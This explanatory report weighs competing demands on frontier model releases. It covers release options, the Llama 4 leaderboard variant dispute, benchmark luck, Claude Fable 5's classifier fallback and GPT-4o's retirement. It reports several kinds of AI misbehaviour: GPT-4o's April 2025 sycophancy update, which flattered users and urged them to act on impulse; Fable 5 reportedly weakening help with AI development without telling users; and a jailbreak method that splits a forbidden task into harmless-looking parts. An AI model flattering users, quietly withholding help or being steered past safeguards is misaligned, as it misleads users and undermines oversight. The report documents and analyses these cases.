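# Competing demands on frontier AI model releases

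## What each party wants from a model release, and the ways to release one

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. A few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta in the United States and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China. The model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which the company sets by training. A computer needs the weights to turn a request into an answer. Releasing a model means letting people outside the company use it, study it or build it into their own products. The company can offer it through a chat window, sell access through an API (an interface that lets other people's programs send requests), or publish the weights.

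*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review that more than 100 experts helped to write, says that at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week at the start of 2026. Those users, the firms that build on the models, the researchers who test them and the governments that worry about them want different things from a release. Most of what they want falls under seven demands: public access, predictability, measurable capability, fair evaluation, misuse avoidance, security and compliance.

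### Seven demands and who presses them

Public access means that anyone can use the model, whether or not the company has picked them, so a student with a phone gets the same model as a bank. Consumers push hardest for it because, unlike large firms, they can't negotiate early access. Poorer countries push for it too, though even a free download may not be enough for them. In a foreword to *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026), by Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, the rector of the United Nations University, Tshilidzi Marwala, points out that an openly licensed system remains out of most people's reach where the data, computing power and expertise are elsewhere. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) calculates that running Llama 3.1 405B, a large model that Meta lets anyone download, required at least eight specialised chips, an upfront cost of $200,000.

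Many consumers, as citizens, also want caution. In an October 2026 AP-NORC poll, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). In a Quinnipiac University poll of 1,202 adults a few days earlier, 81% put safety before innovation, though 69% also thought it important to stay ahead of China, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). But the pollsters asked about AI development in general, so the results don't show how much access people would give up for safety.

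Predictability means that a model stays available and behaves the same way, or that users get notice before it changes. For example, an assistant that handled a shop's refunds correctly on Friday should handle them the same way on Monday. Developers who build on a model notice changes first because they have fitted their instructions to its habits, but enterprises usually have more to lose. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a note for investors, describes a coding tool so embedded in customers' software pipelines and compliance systems that they keep it even when a rival releases a better model. It gives a lead on benchmarks (standard tests) a half-life of only six to twelve months. This customer loyalty is good news for investors, but it also means that a supplier can alter something its customers cannot easily replace. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026) attributes the problem to the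 fact that the provider knows the model best but does not bear all the consequences of how it works in each customer's setting.

Measurable capability is capability that outsiders can establish with a known test, which lets them check claims and thresholds. Governments need this because they cannot enforce a rule that begins at some level of capability unless somebody can tell who has reached that level. Buyers need it to compare models. For example, a hospital choosing between two models can look up how both did on the same medical questions. Much of the information comes from the system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards, and the developer decides what goes into it. Honest scores also have limits. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that benchmark results alone do not reliably predict how useful or dangerous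 a model will be in practice.

Fair evaluation means that testers who are free to publish their results test the version of each model that people actually get, under the same conditions for every developer. Academic researchers push hardest for this, since their findings are worth little otherwise, and competitors join them when a rival's flattering score draws customers away. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a Stanford report, raised the concern that auditors with early access might seem at risk of losing it if they shared unflattering results. It proposed having a neutral third party choose who gets early access.

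Misuse avoidance means preventing users from getting the model's help in causing serious harm. For example, a chatbot can explain how to store pesticide but should not explain how to make it deadlier. Governments push for this, with considerable public support. Brian O'Neill of Quinnipiac said the university's poll showed that Americans worried much more about people using AI to harm others than about future AI threatening humans. Misuse is hard to prevent because many requests and skills are dual-use, meaning they serve both legitimate and harmful ends. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for the key weaknesses of national strategies against biological threats. The answer could train a health official or guide an attacker, and the wording of the request is not enough to tell which.

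Security means protecting the model from theft or copying, and protecting computer systems and states from what the model can do. A bank that uses a model wants both kinds of protection. Labs fear theft because a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and governments fear it because a thief could remove the safeguards. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, public case of stolen weights, though they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers. Some competitors have the opposite interest, because they can gain from distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities. Distillation requires only a customer's access to the model.

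Compliance means meeting the legal duties and government orders that apply to a release. For example, a San Francisco company that offers its model in Paris has to follow EU law there. Governments demand compliance, and so do enterprise customers, because a bank or a hospital answers to its own regulator for the tools it uses. The duties are new, and *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI as sources of a duty to report periodically.

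The lab has reasons to care about all seven demands, and it also has to earn money. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, warned investors in the share prospectus it filed in October 2026 that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026). An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* advised investors to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow releases or limit what the company earns from its most capable models. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), read the prospectus as saying that Anthropic would not slow down alone, and that it expected to lose to its rivals if it failed to use AI to build better AI. Staff also have a stake, since labs increasingly use their strongest models to automate research, and employees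 work with a model before anyone outside can.

### From internal use to downloadable weights

Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, describes six levels of access to a model, whereas public argument tends to treat releases as either open or closed. Outsiders can audit and study a more open model better, but the developer has a harder time controlling its risks. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, had already argued for the middle of the range, where the developer keeps the model on its own servers and lets people use it remotely in some ways but not others.

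The first well-known use of such thinking was OpenAI's release of GPT-2, a text generator, in four sizes between February and November 2019. The company held back the larger sizes because it feared they would be used for fake news and automated spam. Its report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), by Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, found minimal evidence of misuse. Students elsewhere had meanwhile built copies. Shevlane does not count GPT-2 as structured access, because OpenAI chose which files to release but had no control over them afterwards.

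The most closed option is to keep a model for internal use only. The company can then monitor every use, change the model at will and switch it off, all without telling anyone outside. This secrecy is also the objection to internal-only use. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) found that governance of internal deployment appeared to be absent, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that far less is known about how companies decide on internal use than on public release. The company may still use a model for its own code and research even if no customer has access to it.

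The next option is release to vetted partners, or trusted access, as when Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders of computer systems. The developer knows each user by name and can withdraw access, but it cannot see everything, since partners may share passwords or screens. It has little control if it gives partners the model's weights. Solaiman notes that the weights of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, leaked 12 days after its first, hosted release. The argument for giving defenders access first is that they need more time. A defender has to build and test a repair, while an attacker only has to turn the flaw into a weapon, so equal access helps the attacker more. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models the release as a game between a lab, a defender and an attacker. Early access for defenders is the lab's best choice in 80 to 95% of its simulated cases. Those percentages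 depend on inputs that the study took from language models instead of a panel of experts, so the reasoning about repair times deserves more weight than the percentages.

A hosted service with filters is open to anyone who signs up or pays. Its filters are safety classifiers, separate AI systems that check requests before they reach the model and answers before they reach the user, and block or reroute any they flag as risky. Because everything runs on the company's servers, the company can log requests, limit their number, close accounts, fix a weakness for all users at once and retire the model. Bengio and colleagues rate filters as very effective against accidental harm and misuse, but say they require extra computing power and are somewhat vulnerable to attack.

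The usual attack is a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. One method splits a forbidden task into parts that look harmless. For example, a user who wants to hotwire a car can ask in one conversation how to reach the ignition switch and in another which wires have to touch. A single project collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. The company can respond by making its classifier stricter, but the classifier will then produce more false positives, which are harmless requests treated as harmful, such as a mechanic's question about ignition wiring. In dual-use fields, false positives probably most often affect the professionals with the best reasons to ask.

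A hosted service for all drops that outer layer and relies on what the model learned in training about when to refuse. The company keeps its logs and can still close accounts, change the model or withdraw it, but it acts after the model has answered. In practice the two kinds of hosted service overlap, since most companies do some screening. Customers who care about predictability complain that, with both kinds, the same control that lets a company repair a model overnight lets it make other changes just as quickly.

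A company that releases downloadable weights gives up all of this. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) lists what a host can do, from limiting request rates and investigating abuse to discontinuing the model, and notes that none of these measures work on downloaded copies. It cites an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an earlier Meta model, for under $200 of computing. Hosting sites can take the files down, which stops casual users but not people who already have a copy. The company therefore cannot fully undo the release of an open-weight model such as OpenAI's gpt-oss. Users who run a model on their own machines can keep the same version for as long as they like, avoid sending private data to anyone, and adapt the model to a language that its maker neglected.

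Unless people can download a model, one company decides who may do what with it, and Shevlane responds to the charge that such structured access concentrates power. One answer is that governments or independent bodies could set the terms of access. Another is that handing out a technology lets each person use it but gives them no say in how others use it, and the already powerful often gain most. For example, an employee cannot turn workplace surveillance software on the boss. This example is convincing, but it does not cover speakers of a small language who want to adapt a model themselves. They would gain more from downloading it than from a vote on somebody else's terms. Outside rules also answer the charge only where they exist.

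The table gives expectations, not findings. The releases of April 2025 to December 2026 put them to the test.

| Release option | Expected to serve | Expected to harm |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Security, misuse avoidance | Public access, measurable capability, fair evaluation |
| Vetted partners | Security, misuse avoidance | Public access, fair evaluation |
| Hosted service with filters | Public access, misuse avoidance, compliance | Predictability, fair evaluation |
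| Hosted service for all | Public access, measurable capability | Predictability, misuse avoidance, security |
| Downloadable weights | Public access, predictability, fair evaluation | Misuse avoidance, security, compliance with any later order to withdraw |

The entries for security and misuse avoidance hold only while the people a lab fears cannot get similar capabilities elsewhere. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) therefore recommends that a lab estimate how likely each kind of user is to get the capability with and without the release. A restriction that delays a well-funded attacker by a few weeks may delay a small hospital's security team by a year. The early evidence on vetted access has the same limit. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) reports that firms with access to Anthropic's restricted model more than doubled their disclosures of software flaws within six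 months, relative to Chinese firms. Once attackers have comparable models, however, the outcome depends on the relative strength of attackers and defenders.

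## Llama 4 in April 2025: whether the model tested is the model released

In early April 2025 Meta released two open-weight models, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick. The launch announcement, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced in *llama 4*, gave Maverick an LMArena score of 1417 and credited it to "an experimental chat version". On LMArena's leaderboard, then called Chatbot Arena, anyone can type a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. LMArena turns the votes into ratings like those used in chess. According to *Llama’s Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*, the experimental version reached second place, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

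People who downloaded Maverick got a different model from the one LMArena had first ranked. Heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* reported that testers soon noticed the mismatch. LMArena then ranked the released version as well, and it came 32nd, below several older models, according to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

The Verge Today's *Meta llama 4 maverick benchmarks gaming* quoted an email in which Meta's spokesperson, Ashley Gabriel, described the leaderboard entry as a "chat optimized version" and said that Meta experimented "with all types of custom variants". LMArena answered the complaints in a statement of 8 April, which Willison (2025) reproduced. LMArena said that Meta had misread its policy and should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to suit human preferences. LMArena also published more than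 2,000 head-to-head results for people to inspect and said it was updating its rules.

Meta had disclosed the experiment by using the word "experimental" in its announcement, but a developer choosing a model by rank would hardly have guessed that the second-place model could not be downloaded. LMArena could correct the ranking within days because the released model was open-weight. Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that when a maker only hosts its model, voters have no guarantee that the version on the leaderboard is the one on sale.

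### Private variants and voting data

Several of the researchers behind that paper work at Cohere, an AI company that had entered its own open-weight models on the leaderboard. In late 2024 they noticed that voters seemed to see one of these models less often than larger rivals' models. They assembled records of 2 million votes, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. To find tests that LMArena had not announced, they also collected 5,800 match-ups from early 2025 and asked the unnamed models who had made them. They attributed a model to a company if its answers consistently gave that company's name.

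This method can occasionally misattribute a model. It identified 27 private variants from Meta before Llama 4 and ten from Google. Reka, a start-up, had one, and academic labs had none. A company could see all its variants' scores and publish only that of the variant it preferred.

Testing also gives companies data, because a company that hosts its own model receives every request that voters send to that model. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the voting data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models shared 29.7%. LMArena showed some companies' models far more often than others'. At their peak, models from Google and OpenAI took part in 34% of a day's match-ups, and Reka's in 3.3%.

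To measure the value of such data, the researchers trained three copies of a small Cohere model, with leaderboard data making up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training mix. They compared each copy with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult requests taken from the leaderboard, with GPT-4o as the judge. The copy without leaderboard data won 23.5% of the comparisons, the second copy 42.7% and the third 49.9%, a 112% increase over the first. On MMLU, a general knowledge exam, the first copy scored 66.5%, the second 64.4% and the third 65.9%. The training seems to have taught the model to answer leaderboard requests well without making it more knowledgeable. It helps that some requests recur word for word, as 7.3% of those from December 2024 did in January.

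LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputed much of this. It fairly objected that ArenaHard uses a machine judge instead of human votes, so the 112% figure does not apply to the leaderboard. Singh and colleagues point to a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard and the leaderboard's rankings, but a correlation among ordinary models does not show how far a model would climb after training on the leaderboard's own requests. The experiment is good evidence that the data helps, but it only weakly supports an estimate of how much.

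LMArena also said that open models accounted for 40.9% of the leaderboard, not the 8.8% it attributed to the paper. The 8.8% covers only fully open-source models, a narrower class than open-weight models. The paper's shares for the two classes add up to 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

On access, LMArena replied that any company could test as many variants as capacity allowed, under a policy public since March 2024, and that it had helped Cohere itself test nine. But it also promised to state explicitly that every provider may test several variants, which suggests the published policy had been somewhat unclear. LMArena added that it had always published results only for publicly available models, a claim that is hard to reconcile with the experimental Maverick's second place.

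### How much the best of 27 scores owes to luck

The two sides disagreed most about how far a company can raise its score by testing many variants and publishing the best. Every score contains some random error, because it depends on which opponents a model happened to be matched with and which voters judged it.

Suppose a company enters 27 equally good variants and the random error in each score has a standard deviation of 10 points. Each variant has about a 2.3% chance of scoring at least 20 points above its true level, but the chance that at least one of the 27 does so is 1 − 0.9772²⁷, or about 46%. On average, the highest of the 27 scores is 20 points too high. This average error grows slowly with the number of variants, from about 6 points with two to 15 with ten and 22 with fifty. On the usual chess rating scale, a 20-point lead means winning about 53% of the votes against the lower-rated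 model. That small edge can move a model up several places where scores are close.

The calculation assumes that the errors are independent, equally large and follow a bell curve, that the company publishes the highest score, and that nobody collects new votes afterwards. An error of 10 points is realistic for a new entry. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1052 and 1069, with margins of roughly 20 points either way. Four other models ranked between the two copies. LMArena correctly replied that the gap was noise, since the margins overlap, but a company that keeps the higher of two scores benefits from that noise.

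The 27 variants are probably not equally good. If their true quality also varies, with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best score will average about 28 points above the middle of the group. Half of that lead will be luck, and the other half will be there because private testing found a better model. Singh and colleagues also entered two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1097 and 1059.

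More votes shrink the error. LMArena estimated the boost at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said it fades to nothing as new votes arrive. By the same formula, a boost of that size implies an error of about 5 points. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports larger but inconsistent simulated gains, about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 points from twenty in another. LMArena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread in their simulation arbitrarily. A boost of 10 to 20 points looks more believable than one of 100.

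Luck of that size probably cannot explain Maverick's fall of 30 places. The two Aya-Vision-32B versions scored 38 points apart, but only nine other models ranked between them. Voters most likely did prefer Maverick's experimental version. If so, new votes on that version would have confirmed its rank, and only a test of the released model could reveal the problem.

### What buyers, rivals and labs want from a score

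Buyers want to know how well a product will do their own work, at a price they will pay. Rivals care more about the rules, and want every company to get the same number of tries and the same exposure to voters. Cohere's complaint was of this kind, which is a reason to check its figures but not to dismiss them.

Labs want an accurate private score during development and a high public score on launch day. Near the end of development, a lab usually has several candidate models, perhaps one that is better at code and another that is better at conversation, and votes can show which one people prefer. Anonymous testing keeps the launch secret, and buyers don't need scores for discarded models they could never have bought. Testing unreleased variants is therefore not unfair in itself. It becomes a problem when a lab publishes a score that it selected for being high, or attaches the score to a different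 model.

Singh and colleagues accept private testing but want LMArena to publish every variant's score and cap the number tested, for example at three at a time. LMArena chose a milder remedy. If a company has tested more than ten models in parallel, LMArena will mark the released model's score as "provisional" until it has 2,000 new votes. This seems the better way to fix the selection problem, because new votes correct for a lucky score without revealing how unreleased variants performed. But the threshold looks too high, since choosing the best of ten variants can already add 15 points. The remedy also doesn't address the extra data companies get by testing more variants. Cohere's own share of the prompts rose from 5.9% with one variant to 19.4% with three, and only a cap would limit that advantage.

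### Comparing released models in late 2026

By late 2026, independent testers were running many of the comparisons on the models that customers could use. The company Artificial Analysis (2026), for example, gives each model the same nine tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge, and combines the results into an Intelligence Index. In the version it launched in October, 60% of the index depends on private questions or withheld answers, which makes it harder for labs to train on the test.

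Changing the tests also changes the scores. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 66 at the start of September but 53 in a later comparison, Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1 vs Claude Opus 5*. Buyers can therefore compare scores only within one version of the index. Artificial Analysis (2026) had delayed updates to keep the index stable through several big launches, until it judged that models were improving too fast to wait.

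Epoch AI, a research institute, combines results from many benchmarks into a single scale. Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 on that scale by 166 to 164 overall but trailed it by 164 to 167 in software engineering. The choice of tasks can decide which model ranks first. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Fable 5.2 ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Nine days later, in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked Astra first on a benchmark that includes chip design, law and trading.

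Even when a model has high benchmark scores, a buyer can't be sure how well it will do real work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch gave six models, including the top two on its own index, tasks that its staff do, and no model met its standard for employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives several reasons for such gaps between scores and real work, including that developers sometimes train a model to do well on the benchmark.

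Buyers can no longer tell from a model's name which score applies, because labs sell the same model at several effort settings, which control how much it works on a task before answering. Artificial Analysis scored Claude Opus 5.5 at 35 on low effort and 58 on maximum effort, which cost about ten times as much per task ($10.04 against $0.98). On low effort, Opus 5.5 scored one point below the much smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 on maximum effort. The gap was narrower for Fable 5.1, which Artificial Analysis (2026) scored between 58 and 66 across five settings in September, though the highest setting used 11 times as much output as the lowest.

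Headline rankings usually show each model at its highest effort setting. That suits a government that wants to know what a model can do, but a firm that pays for low effort needs the score at that setting. At maximum effort, Fable 5.2 takes 44 minutes and costs $26.54 per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. The software around a model also affects its score. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) compared coding models inside their makers' own tools, so OpenAI's ran in Codex and Anthropic's in Claude Code. Many customers use the models this way, but the scores reflect the model and the tool together.

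### Scoring a product that hands requests to a weaker model

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, made it harder still to say which model a score describes. Its safety classifiers could send a flagged request to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic called fallback. Artificial Analysis (2026) tested the product before launch with Anthropic's cooperation and ranked it first on its index, with a score of 64.9 and a note that Opus 4.8 had served as the fallback model. Fallback occurred on about 8% of tasks, mostly science questions, but on only 2% of the office tasks that made up one of the index's tests (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Anthropic reported fallback in under 5% of sessions, which need not conflict with either figure because it describes ordinary customer use rather than test questions.

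*Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how other testers handled the switch differently. Vals AI, another testing company, published one set of scores that included the fallback answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure. Counting refusals as failures barely changed Fable 5's overall score, which went from 75.14% to 74.92%. But its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, which moved it from second place to 94th. For Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, the evaluators reported separately on the tasks that Fable 5 completed without the fallback. It passed 22.8% of those, against 23.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 15.8% for Opus 4.8. With the diverted tasks included, Fable 5 passed 22.0% and GPT-5.5 passed 24.0%.

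Each of these scores suits a different reader. The score with fallback describes what customers receive if their requests resemble the test's. It is close enough for a law firm, which will rarely trigger the filters, but a biology lab may trigger them so often that Opus 4.8 would handle much of its work. API customers have to turn fallback on. If they don't, flagged requests get no answer, and the score that counts refusals as failures is the accurate one for them. Readers who want to know what the underlying model can do, for instance to judge how dangerous it would be without filters, need the results without fallback. Rival models have to be scored on the same tasks that remain after filtering, since the filters do not remove tasks at random.

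The best practice is therefore to lead with the score that includes fallback, and to publish next to it the fallback rate for each subject and the score that counts refusals as failures. A buyer can use the fallback rate to estimate performance. If a model solves 80% of a firm's tasks and its fallback solves 60%, the firm will get 79.6% when 2% of tasks fall back and 70% when half do.

Testers can only do this if they can see the switch. Claude Code recorded it in a separate log that evaluators had to search, and *Behold Mythos!* reports that at launch Fable 5 also weakened its help with AI development without telling users. Some testers would not run the product at all. The ARC Prize Foundation declined because it keeps its reasoning puzzles secret and Anthropic would have stored them for 30 days. Anthropic can also adjust the filters at any time, so even a carefully measured score applies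 only to Fable 5 as it was on the day of the test.

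## GPT-4o from August 2025 to February 2026: users who want a model to stay the same

GPT-4o had been the default model in ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, for 451 days when GPT-5 replaced it on 7 August 2025. Wu (2026) calculated in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that no default since the original ChatGPT model had lasted longer. Each account lost GPT-4o and seven other models when it received GPT-5, with no notice period, and old conversations reopened in GPT-5. Developers could still use GPT-4o through the API.

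OpenAI had a reason to remove older models from ChatGPT's menu. Willison (2025) points out in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that many people, faced with names like o3 and o4-mini, had stayed with the default and missed a year of improvements. GPT-5 came with a router, software that chooses a model for each request, but the router broke for part of launch day. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a post that Willison (2025) reproduced that this made GPT-5 seem "way dumber".

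Altman gave way within a day, saying on 8 August that Plus subscribers could keep GPT-4o. By 12 August it was back in the menu for all paying users. He promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI withdrew it again. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told The Verge that users would get a warning "just like we do in the API", according to a copy of the interview on techyes.

The protesters had gathered on X under the hashtag #keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 of their English posts from nine days in August. About 13% described depending on GPT-4o for work, and about 27% described an emotional attachment to it. One user, who called the model a partner in a creative business, said losing it without notice was a huge blow. Others objected mainly to having no choice. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so the percentages describe the protest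 and not ChatGPT's users in general.

These groups needed different things from OpenAI. A business can move to a new model if it has time to rewrite its instructions and test the results, but extra time doesn't help much if someone wants to keep talking to GPT-4o.

### Fifteen days' notice

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day and that retiring it would free the company to improve the models most people used. It had brought GPT-4o back partly because subscribers liked its warmth, and it said that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 offered a better personality and controls for tone.

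Fortune (2026) put 0.1% at about 100,000 people, based on an estimated 100 million daily users. The percentage probably understates demand, because only paying customers had been able to choose GPT-4o since August and OpenAI may have counted all its users.

Campaigners called the decision a "calculated breach of trust" in their *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) and complained that OpenAI had not given the promised notice. Their complaint was fair, judged by Turley's comparison with the API. The table combines the ChatGPT dates with those in OpenAI's *Deprecations* and its later API schedule.

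| Version of GPT-4o | Notice | End of access | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| In ChatGPT, first removal | None | 7 August 2025 | 0 |
| In ChatGPT, final retirement | 29 January 2026 | 13 February 2026 | 15 |
| API, "chatgpt-4o-latest" | 18 November 2025 | 17 February 2026 | 91 |
| API, copy dated May 2024 | 22 April 2026 | 23 October 2026 | 184 |
| API, copies dated August and November 2024 | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 92 |

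Business and education customers also kept GPT-4o longer than individual subscribers. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, they could use it until 3 April inside Custom GPTs, assistants that customers set up for particular tasks. OpenAI has since given ChatGPT users more notice before retiring some models. In May 2026 it gave 90 days' notice for o3 and 30 days' notice for GPT-4.5.

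### Snapshots, aliases and routers

Predictability covers availability, stable behaviour and notice of changes, and GPT-4o's users often had one of these without the others. The model stayed in ChatGPT for most of 641 days, but OpenAI had made five major updates to its personality and helpfulness by May 2025. When OpenAI announced one of these updates in August 2024, it admitted that it could not yet describe exactly how the answers differed, according to its *Model Release Notes*.

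Developers can avoid unexpected changes to a model by using a dated snapshot, a fixed copy with a date in its name, such as gpt-4o-2024-11-20. A shop that has tested its refund assistant on a snapshot gets the same model until the shutdown date. The shop can check the provider's list of shutdown dates, called a deprecation schedule, to see how long it has to test a successor. ChatGPT users can't choose a snapshot. They see a name like "GPT-4o" in a menu and get whichever version is current.

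Developers have the same experience when they use a moving alias, a name that the provider can point at a new version at any time. A product that uses one can improve without any work by its developer, but it can also get worse overnight. The alias chatgpt-4o-latest followed the version in ChatGPT. OpenAI still offers a similar alias, chat-latest, which it pointed at a newer model on 7 October 2026 while recommending its GPT-6 models for finished products.

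In March 2025, OpenAI said it planned to turn the latest chat version of GPT-4o into a dated snapshot "in the coming weeks". Wu found that it never did, and that the newest snapshot dates from November 2024. When the alias for the chat version closed, four days after GPT-4o was retired from ChatGPT, only business and education customers with Custom GPTs could still use versions later than that snapshot. Developers could still use a model called GPT-4o for almost another year, but it was older than the one the #keep4o campaign had protested to keep.

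Routers make behaviour harder to predict even when no model changes, because two similar questions can go to different models. Willison noted that this bothered experienced users, who could avoid some of the unpredictability by selecting GPT-5 Thinking themselves. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* reported that other users suspected the router was sending their requests to cheaper models. Developers who name a model in the API bypass ChatGPT's router.

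From September 2025, routing also affected subscribers who had selected GPT-4o. Turley confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to a reasoning model or GPT-5 in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whatever model the user had chosen. Users could find out which model was active by asking ChatGPT. GPT-4o was still in the menu, but some subscribers could not rely on it in the conversations that mattered most to them.

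### The update that OpenAI reversed within days

A few months earlier, OpenAI had needed to change GPT-4o quickly because an update it rolled out on 24 and 25 April 2025 had made the model sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The cause lay in the last stage of training, when a model writes answers, reward signals score them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes reward agreement. This change and others had each looked beneficial on their own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal, which had kept flattery in check.

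OpenAI missed the problem in its checks before launch. The model did well on the standard tests, none of which measured sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because of the users' reaction.

By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. This quickly reduced the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In June it also withdrew a version of o4-mini that was less than a week old, after its monitoring tools detected an increase in flagged content.

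A rule requiring months of notice before any change would have left hundreds of millions of people with the sycophantic model. An exception for restoring an earlier version would avoid that and make changes only slightly less predictable, since users already know that version. The exception works only if the lab keeps the earlier version ready to run. Releasing a new model requires more caution because it can introduce new problems, as the April update did.

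OpenAI also admitted that it had told users too little. Its release note had mentioned "subtle changes" that would make GPT-4o feel more intuitive. The company promised to announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations, and to block a launch over personality problems even if test results looked good.

But a company can't announce a change it hasn't noticed. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI shortened GPT-5.2's thinking time on two settings and accidentally shortened it on a third, Extended, which people choose for hard questions. It corrected the mistake on 4 February. For 25 days, subscribers got less thinking than they had asked for, although the model and its name stayed the same.

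### Whether GPT-4o was safe to keep

Concern about GPT-4o continued after the April rollback. Shortly before launching GPT-5, OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. Later in August, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI over his conversations with the model. Seven more lawsuits followed in November, several of them over deaths. OpenAI denied in court that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death.

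Some people inside and outside OpenAI saw these problems as a reason to end access sooner. In November 2025, a member of its technical staff who posts as roon wrote that GPT-4o was "an insufficiently aligned model and I hope it dies soon" (quoted in Wu). *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) cites a researcher who saw the protest itself as a warning, because a model that is good at winning people's affection can lead them to fight its retirement. That is possible, but it doesn't justify dismissing every objection, since people whose businesses depended on GPT-4o had a practical reason to complain, whatever they felt about the model.

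Keeman and Keeman tested whether newer models had less empathy, as many protesters said. They wrote 14 conversations of ten turns each, on subjects such as grief, panic attacks and thoughts of suicide, and ran each one five times with GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. An AI judge scored the 2,100 answers from 1 to 10. The average empathy scores were almost the same, at 8.73 for GPT-4o and 8.83 for GPT-5-mini.

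The models differed more on safety. GPT-5-mini, the newer model, was better at recognising a crisis, averaging 9.20 to GPT-4o's 8.41. In a conversation with a minor about self-harm, GPT-4o's score fell to 3.6 in the early turns, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8. But GPT-5-mini was more willing to give advice that, under the scoring rules, should be left to professionals. GPT-4o scored 9.70 for avoiding unsafe advice and GPT-5-mini 9.28, and GPT-4o led by about two points in the conversation about panic attacks.

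The study gives a good reason to move people in crisis away from GPT-4o, but it is weaker evidence that users were wrong about what they had lost. An AI judge's empathy score may not capture the humour or rhythm that users were used to. The researchers also accessed GPT-4o through the API, so they may not have tested the version that ChatGPT users missed.

Routing was a narrower remedy than retirement because subscribers could still use GPT-4o to write a short story, while a conversation about self-harm would go to another model. If the router caught most of the dangerous conversations, a few more months of notice would probably have added little risk. OpenAI's retirement announcement did not mention sycophancy or the lawsuits, and the company kept selling older versions of GPT-4o to developers. Willison had expected some determined users to move to other companies' chat apps that use the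 API, where ChatGPT's router would not protect them.

### What labs promise, and what old models cost

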